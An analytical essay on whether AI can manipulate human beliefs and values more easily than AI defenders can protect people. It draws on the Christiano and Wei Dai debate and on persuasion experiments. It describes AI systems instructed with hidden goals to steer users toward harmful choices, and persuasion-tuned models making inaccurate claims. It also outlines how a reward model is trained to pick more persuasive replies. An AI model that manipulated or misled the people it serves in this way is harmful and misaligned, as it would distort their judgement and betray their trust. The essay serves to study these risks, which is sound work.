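# Whether AI can manipulate human minds more easily than AI can defend them

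## The claim and where it comes from

Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI systems could do harm and how to prevent it, disagree about whether AI will make people easier to manipulate than to protect. Pessimists argue that an AI trying to change what a person believes or values has an advantage over an equally capable AI trying to protect that person. They think this advantage comes from the tasks themselves, so improving both AIs at the same rate would not remove it.

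Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about the problem for years, once described a scenario to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, with Christiano as the victim. Someone tells an AI to talk to Christiano in that person's name, for as long as it takes, to maximise the chance that he adopts some ideology and spreads it to his friends, without setting off whatever filters he uses. For months the AI and Christiano chat amiably about philosophy and how to live. Christiano's own AI, which is just as capable, reads every message as it arrives and sees a friendly acquaintance giving reasons for a view. People regularly change their minds about politics and religion through conversations like that, and are often glad afterwards. His AI may therefore cut him off from a friend if it blocks the messages, or let someone convert him if it doesn't.

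The attacker is the AI doing the persuading, or the person who directs it. The defender is the AI reading the messages, and Christiano is its principal, the person whose wishes it should serve. The defender in this story is aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its principal wants, but it is still vulnerable to the attacker.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Persuasion worries Christiano in particular because it threatens an argument he would like to use. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano 2019) starts from a world in which unaligned AIs control 1% of all resources and humans, helped by aligned AIs, control the other 99%. Whatever plan the unaligned AIs have for growing their share, the humans can tell their own AIs to follow an analogous one. If the humans split their holdings into 99 parts, each as large as the unaligned part and as good at growing, they should finish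 with about 99% of the influence over the long-run future. This argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, humans with similar resources have an analogous one. The name comes from a proof technique in game theory in which one player borrows the other's winning strategy. The influence has to be flexible, as money is, so that people can gather it first and decide later what they want it for.

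The mathematics behind the 99% comes from Jessica Taylor's *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In such a game, each player picks an action and receives a nonnegative share of the prize, and the shares add up to 1. The game is symmetric if swapping two players only swaps their shares. Taylor proved that in a symmetric game, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the expected prize, whatever the unknown facts about the world turn out to be. For k = 100, the large coalition divides into 99 groups, each the size of the opposition, and each group independently draws its actions from the same probability distribution that the opposition uses. By symmetry, all 100 groups expect the same share, so the opposition can expect no more than a hundredth of the prize.

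The proof works only if the majority knows the minority's strategy well enough to copy it. Taylor points out that the right move for gaining resources depends on an agent's circumstances, so the majority must copy the minority's way of turning circumstances into a plan. She leaves open how anyone would infer that from another agent's behaviour. The proof also requires the game to be symmetric, which it may not be when persuasion is involved.

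When Wei Dai pressed Christiano on the word "assumption", Christiano answered that he meant something one grants for the sake of argument. He agreed that the research goal of making the assumption true deserved a different name. His essay goes through eleven ways the assumption could fail, and persuasion comes up in two separate forms.

He calls one of them "persuasion as fragility". An aligned AI serves whatever its principal wants, so anyone who can change what the principal wants can redirect the AI and everything it controls without touching its code. An unaligned AI with a fixed goal has no principal to persuade. Influence could therefore pass only from humans to the unaligned AI, and even a slow loss would be enough. If persuasion shifted 2% of human-held resources to the unaligned AI each year (an invented rate) and nothing flowed back, humans who began with 99% of all resources would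 hold less than half within 35 years. But influence could also pass the other way, because AI systems have weaknesses too. Someone who obtained a copy of the unaligned AI could search at leisure for inputs that redirect it.

The other is "asymmetric persuasion", the possibility that some values are easier to spread than others. Suppose every faction runs an equally skilful campaign. If all values spread equally well, each faction roughly keeps its share. But if the values that unaligned AIs want to spread are catchier, humans can't keep their share by copying the AIs' strategy, because the same campaign wins fewer converts for less catchy values.

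Asymmetric persuasion depends on what is being spread, but fragility is a separate problem that would remain even if all sets of values spread equally easily.

Christiano returned to the subject in a later essay, *decoupling deliberation from competition*. He hopes people can leave competition to their AIs while they deliberate, which means thinking and talking to work out what is true or what they want. Persuasion undermines this separation because much of deliberation is talking to other people, and competitors can use those conversations to influence them. He does not think intent alignment, which means building AIs that try to do what their principals want, addresses this problem, and he is unsure that it has a clean solution.

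In the discussion under that essay, Wei Dai asked what fraction of the future's potential value people will lose by deliberating badly, which includes falling for bad ideas and then having their AIs lock them in. He guessed easily more than 50%. Christiano guessed about 10% from failures that the wisest living people could avoid and another 10% from harder ones. These guesses aren't based on data, and they cover much besides manipulation, such as people talking themselves into bad ideas. Christiano, the more optimistic of the two, still rated the problem as comparable in importance to AI alignment and thought it received something like a tenth or a hundredth of the investment.

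### Wei Dai's version

Wei Dai stated the asymmetry directly before Christiano's 2019 essay. He expected a world with many AIs, some unaligned and others aligned to different owners. Everyone would have a reason to use their own AI to shift other people's values, even when the victims lost more than the manipulator gained. He argued that manipulating people's values and defending them would be very different tasks in that world.

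Manipulating someone is a straightforward optimisation problem. The attacker can check whether the target now professes the values the attacker wanted to instil, or has begun to act in ways that benefit the attacker, so an AI can learn to manipulate by trial and error. The defender has no such test, because training an AI to stop manipulation requires first telling it apart from useful information and honest discussion, and Wei Dai saw no clear way to do that. He considered the crude remedy of cutting off all outside contact, including contact with other humans, since any of them might be repeating what an AI had told them. But this would badly stunt the moral development of the person it was meant to protect.

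He called the asymmetry "apparent", and the hedge is worth keeping because the argument rests on two claims, either of which could fail without the other. The first is that persuaders get a clear and easily obtained signal of success. The second is that nobody can yet state the distinction a defender would have to enforce. If someone stated it in a form a machine could check, the defender would have a training signal too, and much of the gap would close. Otherwise, the defender stays handicapped however good its underlying model becomes, unless it can protect people in a way that doesn't depend on the distinction.

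Wei Dai paired this with a second danger that involves no attacker. A well-meaning AI, asked for help with a moral question, might come up with an argument that is wrong but irresistible. This is a real problem, but the asymmetry between attack and defence does not bear on it directly.

### What counts as manipulation

Much therefore depends on the word "manipulation", which has no settled definition. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, review the research on persuasion by language models and define its terms from broad to narrow. Influence is the broadest term and includes coercion. Persuasion is influence that works through a person's own thinking and that the person could in principle resist. They divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which uses reasons and evidence openly, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in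 how someone makes decisions. Deception is manipulation that works by planting false beliefs.

This report's usage stays close to theirs. Persuasion means any attempt, fair or unfair, to change what someone believes, values or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement instead of informing it. This definition doesn't require secrecy, because a person can know that someone is playing on their guilt and give in anyway. Philosophers have proposed several rival accounts of what separates manipulation from other persuasion.

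Jones and Bergen doubt that a clear line exists in many cases, such as the selective use of facts. In the months-long conversation, every statement could be true and every argument respectable, so a defender that checks messages one at a time for lies would find none. The attacker's AI might still leave out opposing evidence and raise each topic on the evening when the person will be most receptive, and human friends do milder versions of both.

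Another difficulty is that ordinary definitions of lying and manipulating refer to what the speaker believes and intends, and Jones and Bergen note that researchers disagree over whether language models have beliefs or intentions. This disagreement mostly doesn't affect the present question. The attacker in Wei Dai's case includes a human who has intentions, and where no human is involved, it is enough that a system's training or instructions reward it for changing people's minds.

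### Four asymmetries that people run together

Writers on AI persuasion use the word "asymmetry" for several comparisons, and they often treat evidence about one as if it settled another.

Wei Dai's argument is about whether it is easier for one AI to manipulate a person or for another to protect them. The comparison does not depend on whether the belief at stake is true, because if an attacker frightens somebody into a correct opinion, the defender has still failed to protect them.

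Comparing falsehood with truth means comparing messages. Some persuasion techniques, such as flattery, are symmetric, meaning that they work for falsehoods as well as for truths. Others are asymmetric and work much better for truths, as a proof does when the reader can check it. If asymmetric techniques came to dominate public argument, liars would be worse off. The acquaintance of Christiano's who has the ideology might not be worse off, because an ideology consists largely of values, and people do not agree on whether values can be true or false, let alone on how to check.

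Wei Dai suggested that an AI serving a simple goal, or a user who believes their own values are simple, has a substantial advantage both in manipulating others and in protecting its own side. Protection would be easier because a user who is certain of a creed can tell the AI to treat every departure from it as damage. Someone who is unsure what matters wants to hear good arguments and be changed by them, so they have to stay open to persuasion, which an attacker can exploit. Simple values can therefore help defenders as well as attackers when the person being defended is a fanatic.

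The remaining comparison is between unscrupulous and scrupulous actors. A party that will lie and threaten has more moves than one that won't. Wei Dai has since built a game to show that scruple (or caution) can make a player lose even when both sides have the same moves. At most one of two players can win. Each values their own victory at 3 and mutual ruin at 0. B values a victory by A at 0, while A, who is more generous, values a victory by B at 2. The players take turns, starting with A. Each may pass, surrender, or press a button that gives them a 60% chance of winning and otherwise ruins both. If both pass, a fair coin decides the winner. On B's turn, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the coin toss is worth 1.5, so B will press. For A, pressing first is worth 1.8, passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 because B will then press, and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders.

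Both players can lose this game, so their shares do not always add up to the same total and Taylor's theorem does not apply. Wei Dai makes this point about the real world. His point is about recklessness, however, and would hold even if nobody ever changed anyone's mind. Defence also doesn't require scruples, since a defender could lie to its own principal to keep them away from a bad influence.

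### What it would mean to match an attacker

The claim is only interesting if attacker and defender are equally capable, a condition called capability parity. If an attacker wins because it runs a newer model, we learn about the model rather than about whether manipulation is easier than defense. Parity here should mean that the two AIs predict equally well how the person will react to a given message and have similar computing power for doing so, even though their tasks differ.

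"Matching" could then mean two things. In the strategy-stealing sense, the human side matches an attack by copying it. If an unaligned AI runs a campaign of manipulation, 99 human groups run their own. If all values spread equally well and converts flow in every direction, each group ends up with about the share of influence it began with. That would preserve Christiano's 99%, but it wouldn't protect the people targeted by the hundred campaigns, whose convictions would depend on which one reached them first.

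In the protective sense, a defender matches an attacker if its principal ends up with roughly the beliefs and values they would have had without the attack, while remaining free to learn from everybody else. Both conditions are needed, since a defender could meet the first by isolating the principal. A looser version, closer to how Christiano pictures it working in practice, would let some attacks succeed as long as attackers lose more than they gain on average, for instance by forfeiting a deposit or facing a lawsuit when caught. Wei Dai's argument casts doubt on whether defenders can match attackers in the protective sense.

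Making the AIs equally capable also does not make the two sides equal, because the defender's side includes a human. Wei Dai raised this in a comment on Christiano's 2019 essay, arguing that people make mistakes about their own interests and that an AI that defers to them will respect some of those mistakes, such as failing to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that the principal doesn't need to understand the strategy. They can give the AI a broad instruction, such as to make money and keep them in control of it, and the AI can work out the rest. This is a good answer when the contest is over money, but a weaker one when it is over the principal's convictions, because the attacker is then trying to manipulate the person who instructs the AI.

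## How an AI is optimised to persuade, and how well it does

Wei Dai's argument starts from the claim that a persuader can easily tell whether it is succeeding. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI systems) and several universities have since used this kind of feedback to train AIs to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. The study shows what an attacker would have to do and how much more persuasive the training makes an AI.

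### The attacker's loop

The attacker first picks a belief and a way to measure it. In this study, each belief was a written position on a political issue, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100. A language model instructed to persuade them then talked with them for up to ten turns, and they rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference, in percentage points, between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

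Next, the attacker turns the ratings into training data. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a reply will persuade the person. In later conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the reward model chose which to send. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. A real attacker would then record the new conversations, retrain, and repeat the process. The researchers trained on a single batch of conversations, so their results cover only one round.

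These methods can work without anyone understanding why a reply is persuasive, and they are cheap. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, calculates that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations with people paid $20 an hour. At that rate, the 56,283 conversations behind the reward model would cost less than $200,000. Advertisers can spend even less per person by showing two versions of a message and counting clicks. Some American campaigns now text voters with chatbots from a firm called Convos, whose system scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to volunteer), according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Campaigns use the scores to decide whom to contact again, but the scores could also help train the next version of the chatbot.

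This feedback is weak because it mostly records what people say straight after a conversation. They may change their minds back within weeks, or may never have believed what they said. An attacker can run follow-up surveys, as the essay points out, but if they come a month later, each round of training takes at least a month.

What people say can also be a poor guide to what they will do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AIs talk to 14,779 British adults about one of eight causes and then invited them to sign a real petition with their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the AIs that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing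 was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Telling the AI to give information about the issue was one of the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures.

One reason may be that opinions moved mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who did. The researchers could also have missed a moderate correlation, because they had so few conditions and the strategies differed little in how many signatures they produced. Still, an attacker who trains an AI on stated opinions can't assume that action will follow, and would do better to train it on the action itself. That is easy for signatures and donations, which a website records automatically, but much harder for votes, which are secret, or for loyalties that take years to show.

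Defenders could use the same measurements, which complicates Wei Dai's argument. A control group shows roughly what people would have thought without the attack, so a developer could reward a defending AI for keeping the ratings of the people it protects close to the control group's. But good arguments also move ratings, so the defender would earn the same reward for suppressing them. It would learn to prevent changes of opinion, when its job is to let people change their minds for good reasons. This problem doesn't arise for an attacker, which can be rewarded for changing opinions by any means.

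### What the training gained

A single round of training made some models considerably more persuasive. In the levers study, choosing replies with the reward model added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The effect of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Imitating successful conversations made no measurable difference. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points from the reward model, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

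Developers' ordinary training, which Hackenburg and colleagues could not inspect, sometimes mattered more than a large increase in computing power. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the version from the previous August, while the researchers' trend line predicts a gain of 3.2 points from training a model with 100 times as much computing power. Skill at persuasion therefore depends on more than a model's size, and an attacker with a small, specially trained model might out-argue a defender running a much bigger one. Someone would have to measure how well each side persuades to establish that they are at parity, because equal scores on general tests would not show it.

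Persuasiveness also depended on the instructions models were given. Models told to focus on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that psychologists regard well, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

Personalisation, which many people fear most, added 0.4 points on average, and no version of it added more than one point. The researchers gave the models each person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also their age, politics and other details. This is a fair test of what a campaign could do with data bought from a broker, but it is much less informative about Wei Dai's scenario, in which the attacker has months of conversation to learn from.

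Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. The researchers' automated check rated 81% of the AIs' claims across the whole study as accurate. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use information and 78% when it was given other instructions. The reward model also lowered the accuracy of open-source models by 2.2 points. When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed, with almost 30% of the claims inaccurate.

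The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods more likely appeared because a model that has to make many claims runs short of good ones. Even so, models made false claims without being told to, because the training rewarded persuasion and didn't account for accuracy.

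These experiments measure persuasion in general. Someone who changes their mind after reading twenty mostly true claims has been at least partly informed, so the ratings cannot show how much of the change came from manipulation.

Researchers disagree about whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. In the levers study, conversation was between 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes a journal article in which neither conversation nor customised messages did better than one basic argument. In both studies, customising messages added little.

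### AI against expert humans

None of this shows whether AI persuades better than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments to find out, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting data. In the first three, each participant discussed a British policy question by text with a human or an AI, without being told which. The AIs were leading commercial models instructed to supply information, the strategy that had worked best in the levers study.

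| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top laypeople from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career.

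Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. The AI's estimated lead over the debaters was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after, with each group compared with the AI in its own experiment.

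The AI lost its lead when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Debaters averaged 54 words a message and took about 95 seconds to write one. Without these limits, the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. With them, it did as well as the coached debaters, give or take about 1.7 points, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

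The researchers think the number of claims explains most of the AI's advantage. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment limited length and speed together, so it can't separate the effect of the claims from that of having time to think of objections between messages. The AI is still a very good persuader at human pace, since it tied with coached champions while writing as slowly as they did.

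In the fourth experiment, participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. The researchers had instructed the AI to explain concretely what a donation achieves, an approach they took from the petition study. They did not repeat this experiment with a slowed-down AI, so only the results on opinions support the explanation that the AI's advantage comes from its speed and volume.

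### What the speed result means for a defender

All of these participants faced the persuader alone, with no AI to help them, so the results are bad news mainly for human defenders. A friend or teacher who tries to argue someone out of a belief by text will write a fraction of what the AI can.

An AI defender can write as quickly as an AI attacker. If the attacker persuades by supplying dozens of relevant facts on demand, an equally capable defender can supply dozens for the other side, so the advantage should largely cancel out. The expert study gives little support to the idea that attack is inherently easier than defence.

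A defending AI may not completely cancel an attacking AI's influence, because both compete for one person's attention. A reader who has just read 37 claims may not want to read 37 replies, and explaining what is wrong with a claim often takes longer than making it. The defender also has to be accurate to do its job, while the attacker loses little by being careless. In the expert study, the correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' feeling that it had lied was 0.05, so they could barely tell when they were being misled. But inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than accurate ones, so a defender that sticks to the truth doesn't lose any persuasiveness per claim.

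Good counterarguments also don't guarantee protection, however fast a defender can write them. A defender that answers every message with an opposing case may leave the person it protects somewhere between the two positions, or push them past the view they would have reached by themselves.

Another option is to slow the attacker. Christiano's AI could limit all incoming messages to a human length and pace while still briefing him at full speed. It wouldn't need to decide which messages were manipulative, so it would avoid the problem that Wei Dai thought made defence so hard. In the expert study, a similar limit cut the AI's effect by 4.2 points, or about 30%. But a limit like this would slow honest and useful correspondents just as much, and most of the effect would remain. It would do even less against the attacker in Wei Dai's scenario, who doesn't need to hurry.

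### How long the effects last

Most of the change wears off. In the levers study, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. David Rand, a senior author of related experiments on voters, put the figure for the United States at about a third in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that a larger share lasted on immigration policy, with 57% of a chatbot's effect remaining after five weeks. A video of a human advocate had about the same effect as the chatbot, both immediately and after five weeks.

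In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants from the expert study again in September 2026, most about ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers offered participants in the donation experiment another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI's earlier appeal nor the canvassers' made a detectable difference.

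A two-point effect almost a year after one fourteen-minute chat is still surprising, and hard to explain as people telling researchers what they wanted to hear. But a two-point shift is far from converting someone. If an attacker gets only one conversation, most of its effect fades over time without any defence.

An attacker has an advantage if it can keep talking to its target. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that it doesn't need to change the target's mind permanently, as long as the target trusts it more than other sources and comes back before the effect fades. It is still an open question whether repeated conversations add up in this way. The *Talk2AI* (2026) dataset, built to study this, has records of 770 Italian adults who talked with AIs in four separate waves.

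### Outside paid surveys

Participants in these studies had agreed to take part and were paid. Outside a survey, the attacker has to find people who will talk to it. Chen and colleagues tried this by advertising a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offering $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

Campaigns have similar trouble getting people to reply. A Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia told CBS News that his campaign had sent 23,000 AI-written texts before the 2026 midterm elections and got about 400 conversations. If 5% of those conversations produced a lasting change of mind, which is roughly the rate Chen and colleagues assume, the campaign would have persuaded about 20 people. However, a consultant whose firm runs such chatbots said that 10% to 20% of people who reply stay for at least an hour, though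 he has an interest in reporting high engagement.

Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. I put little weight on this comparison because it assumes that advertisements keep only 1% of their survey effect in the real world while chatbots keep all of it.

The 1% was the lowest guess among 12 experts. At their median guess of 14%, the same calculation gives a cost of about $7 per persuaded voter for advertisements, far less than for the chatbots. Newer models may narrow that gap, since *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they persuade people more than campaign advertisements do in survey experiments, where Chen and colleagues had found chatbots and advertisements about equally persuasive.

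Experience with ordinary campaigning suggests that AI persuasion will have smaller effects in the real world than in surveys. Thad Kousser and colleagues sent messages about election security to about half of 148,000 sceptical conservative voters around Houston. The messages did not produce the large gains in trust that similar ones had produced in surveys, according to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds* reports that campaign texts raised turnout in the 2018 midterms by a quarter of a percentage point.

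But the difficulty of getting people's attention protects them much less from an AI they already use than from strangers. An attacker who controls an assistant, or can influence what it says, already has the attention of people who ask it for advice every day. The acquaintance in Wei Dai's scenario also has the victim's attention from the start.

### From policy opinions to values

Nearly all of this evidence concerns opinions on policies, many of which participants may have thought little about before. Wei Dai is worried about values, and the few experiments that come closer to testing those give mixed results. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had an AI hold long, sympathetic conversations like those human canvassers use to reduce prejudice. Among 1,108 Americans, prejudice fell by about an eighth of a standard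 deviation, a small change.

Other studies report changes that lasted at least two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested 400 people on intellectual humility, the willingness to admit that one might be wrong. Those who had a reflective conversation with an AI rated themselves as moderately more humble than the control group did, and the difference was just as large 14 days later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) claims a lasting change in values based on people's moral judgements, but only 47 people, mostly in their early twenties, completed its follow-up after about two weeks. In the levers study, more than half of the shift in policy opinions had faded within a month, so two weeks is too soon to tell whether changes in values last longer.

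## The breadth of human weaknesses and the single-flaw argument

Another argument for the attacker's advantage is that people have many weaknesses, and an attacker needs to exploit only one while a defender has to protect against all of them. People give in to flattery, fear, guilt, loneliness, tiredness and the wish to agree with their friends.

Suppose a person has 100 weaknesses, and a defender covers each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that the defender covers all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one is open is about 63%. To bring that down to 5%, the defender would have to cover each weakness with probability 0.9995, which means failing about 20 times less often.

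The result depends heavily on the weaknesses being independent. One defence often covers many of them. For example, a habit of sleeping on big decisions protects someone from flattery, false urgency and their own tiredness. If the 100 weaknesses fall into 10 groups that each hold or fail together, the defender has only 10 chances to fail, and the risk drops to 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. If all 100 depend on one defence, the risk is 1%. Grouping makes breaches rarer but more serious, because each one opens a whole group at once, and the average number of open weaknesses is one in every case.

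The calculation also assumes that one flaw is enough for a large change in belief. The 63% chance of a breach is the figure to worry about if a single open weakness lets the attacker convert someone. The risk is much less alarming if each open weakness lets the attacker shift a belief by only 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the average loss is then 2 points.

The third assumption is that the attacker can find an open weakness before failed attempts give the attack away. Suppose the attacker tries the 100 weaknesses one by one, and each failure carries a 10% risk that the defender notices and ends the contact. The attacker's chance of success is then about 9%, even if all the weaknesses are independent. An attacker who can practise on somebody else first would do better.

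### How strong the known weaknesses are

Psychologists have catalogued many biases, and governments have tried to use them for good through nudges. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options, such as enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. If small changes like this reliably affected what people chose, an attacker would have many ways to manipulate them.

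*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled 447 measured effects and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists consider small to medium. However, journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published results will usually be too high. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data by combining many statistical models of this bias, giving most weight to the models that best predict the data. The corrected average was 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. The average effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12 for nudges that rearrange the options, and from 0.25 to zero for nudges that supply information.

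Their title slightly overstates their results. The combined data fitted a small average effect about as well as no effect, and when the researchers kept only the most precise result from each study, the average rose to 0.11. But Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three different corrections and also got low averages, between −0.01 and 0.08.

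Trials outside academic journals suggest that nudges have small but real effects. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* summarises work by DellaVigna and Linos, who obtained the complete records of two organisations that run nudges at scale. Across 126 trials covering 23 million people, nudges raised the share who did what the organisers wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in academic papers.

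An attacker doesn't need the average nudge to work, because it can pick the best one. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objects to averaging such different interventions. Even assuming severe publication bias, the effects in the nudge data range from about one standard deviation below the average to one above it, so some nudges could be very strong. Szaszi and colleagues warn that much of this range may come from publication bias, and that researchers have barely identified when nudges work. They make an exception for defaults, such as automatic pension enrolment.

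Defaults are of limited use to someone who wants to change another person's values. They work on choices people don't much care about or never get round to making, and people don't adopt an ideology by leaving a default in place. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on emotion and self-control, whether a nudge works depends on whether the person already wanted the option, not on whether they are told about the nudge. Nudges are therefore useful to a government that wants to help people save, but less useful to an attacker who wants to push people towards something they don't want.

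People have many known biases, but most of those that researchers have tried to exploit seem to have weak effects. A bias can be real in a laboratory and still do little to change what someone does. The evidence has an important gap, because the typical nudge is a fixed change that everyone receives once, whereas an AI in conversation could exploit several weaknesses together and drop the ones that aren't working. If their effects add up, many weak biases could together influence someone a great deal.

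### Why people may be hard to manipulate

*Risks from AI persuasion* argues that because our ancestors could gain a lot by manipulating others and lose a lot by being manipulated, natural selection should have removed any easy way for an untrusted stranger to change someone's behaviour in an important matter. The essay points out that deliberate attempts to find such methods have mostly disappointed. MKUltra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments, had little success, although the essay suggests it may have been badly run. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, despite all the money both parties spent on persuading them.

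The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes a fuller version of this case in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that communication could not have lasted if it had regularly harmed listeners, because they would have stopped listening. He concludes that people evolved to check what they hear by comparing it with what they already believe, considering the reasons offered for it, and judging whether the speaker is competent and means well. Mercier thinks that people who are too tired or distracted to make these checks tend to reject the message, and that people are more often too stubborn than too gullible.

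If Mercier is right, the 100 weaknesses are far from independent, because the same suspicion of strangers protects people against flattery, false urgency and invented statistics. An attacker who got past that suspicion could exploit many weaknesses at once, as in the version of the calculation with a few large groups.

Both arguments are about sources that people don't trust. *Risks from AI persuasion* makes an exception for long personal relationships, and compares the possible influence of an AI companion with that of a charismatic, opinionated spouse. A human persuader can't build millions of such relationships, because each one takes years. The essay also speculates that people's sense of whom to trust may be unusually easy to tamper with, which might help explain cults.

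The evolutionary argument is also limited because selection favoured good manipulators as well as good resisters. At most, it should have left people roughly a match for one another. That is no reason to think they would be a match for something much better at manipulation than any human.

### What happens when people trust the adviser

A randomised trial has tested how people respond to AI manipulation when they aren't on guard against it. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to imagine making three decisions with help from an AI. Some chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. Others chose how to deal with low self-esteem, a quarrel with a friend and a critical employer. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Of the three harmful trackers, one probably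 didn't exist, one cost more than the budget allowed, and one looked cheap but required a subscription.

Participants rated the options, talked with an AI agent for at least ten turns and rated the options again. All three agents were versions of GPT-4o with different instructions, and all received the participant's scores on a short personality test. The neutral agent was instructed to help. The manipulative agent had a secret goal of promoting one harmful option. It was told it would earn 100 points if the person chose that option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the good one. The third agent had the same goal and a list of manipulation techniques from the psychological literature, such as charm, guilt and diverting attention.

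In the financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option 61.4% of the time with the manipulative agent, 59.6% with the agent that had the list, and 28.3% with the neutral one. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%.

These figures make the difference look somewhat larger than it was, because they leave out people who chose a harmful option at the start and stuck with it. When those people are included, 71% of financial decisions ended on a harmful option with either manipulative agent, compared with 45% with the neutral one. For emotional decisions, the figures were about 68% and 50%. Many participants evidently found the choices hard even with honest help. The manipulative agents still made bad outcomes much more common and prevented most of the improvement seen with the neutral agent. In the financial decisions, people switched to the good option 32%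 of the time with the neutral agent, but only about 5% of the time with the manipulative ones.

Giving the manipulative agent a list of techniques made almost no difference to participants' decisions. If people had many separate weaknesses, each vulnerable to a different technique, the agent with the list should have been more effective than the one without it, unless GPT-4o already knew the techniques, which is quite likely. A simpler explanation is that both agents relied mainly on people's trust in an assistant that seemed to be on their side. More than three-quarters of participants rated the manipulative agents as helpful. In the financial decisions, 13% of those who had the agent without the list and 29% of those who had the agent with it mentioned signs of a hidden motive. In the emotional decisions, fewer than 10% did so with either agent. The researchers didn't ask about hidden motives,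 so more people may have been suspicious without saying so.

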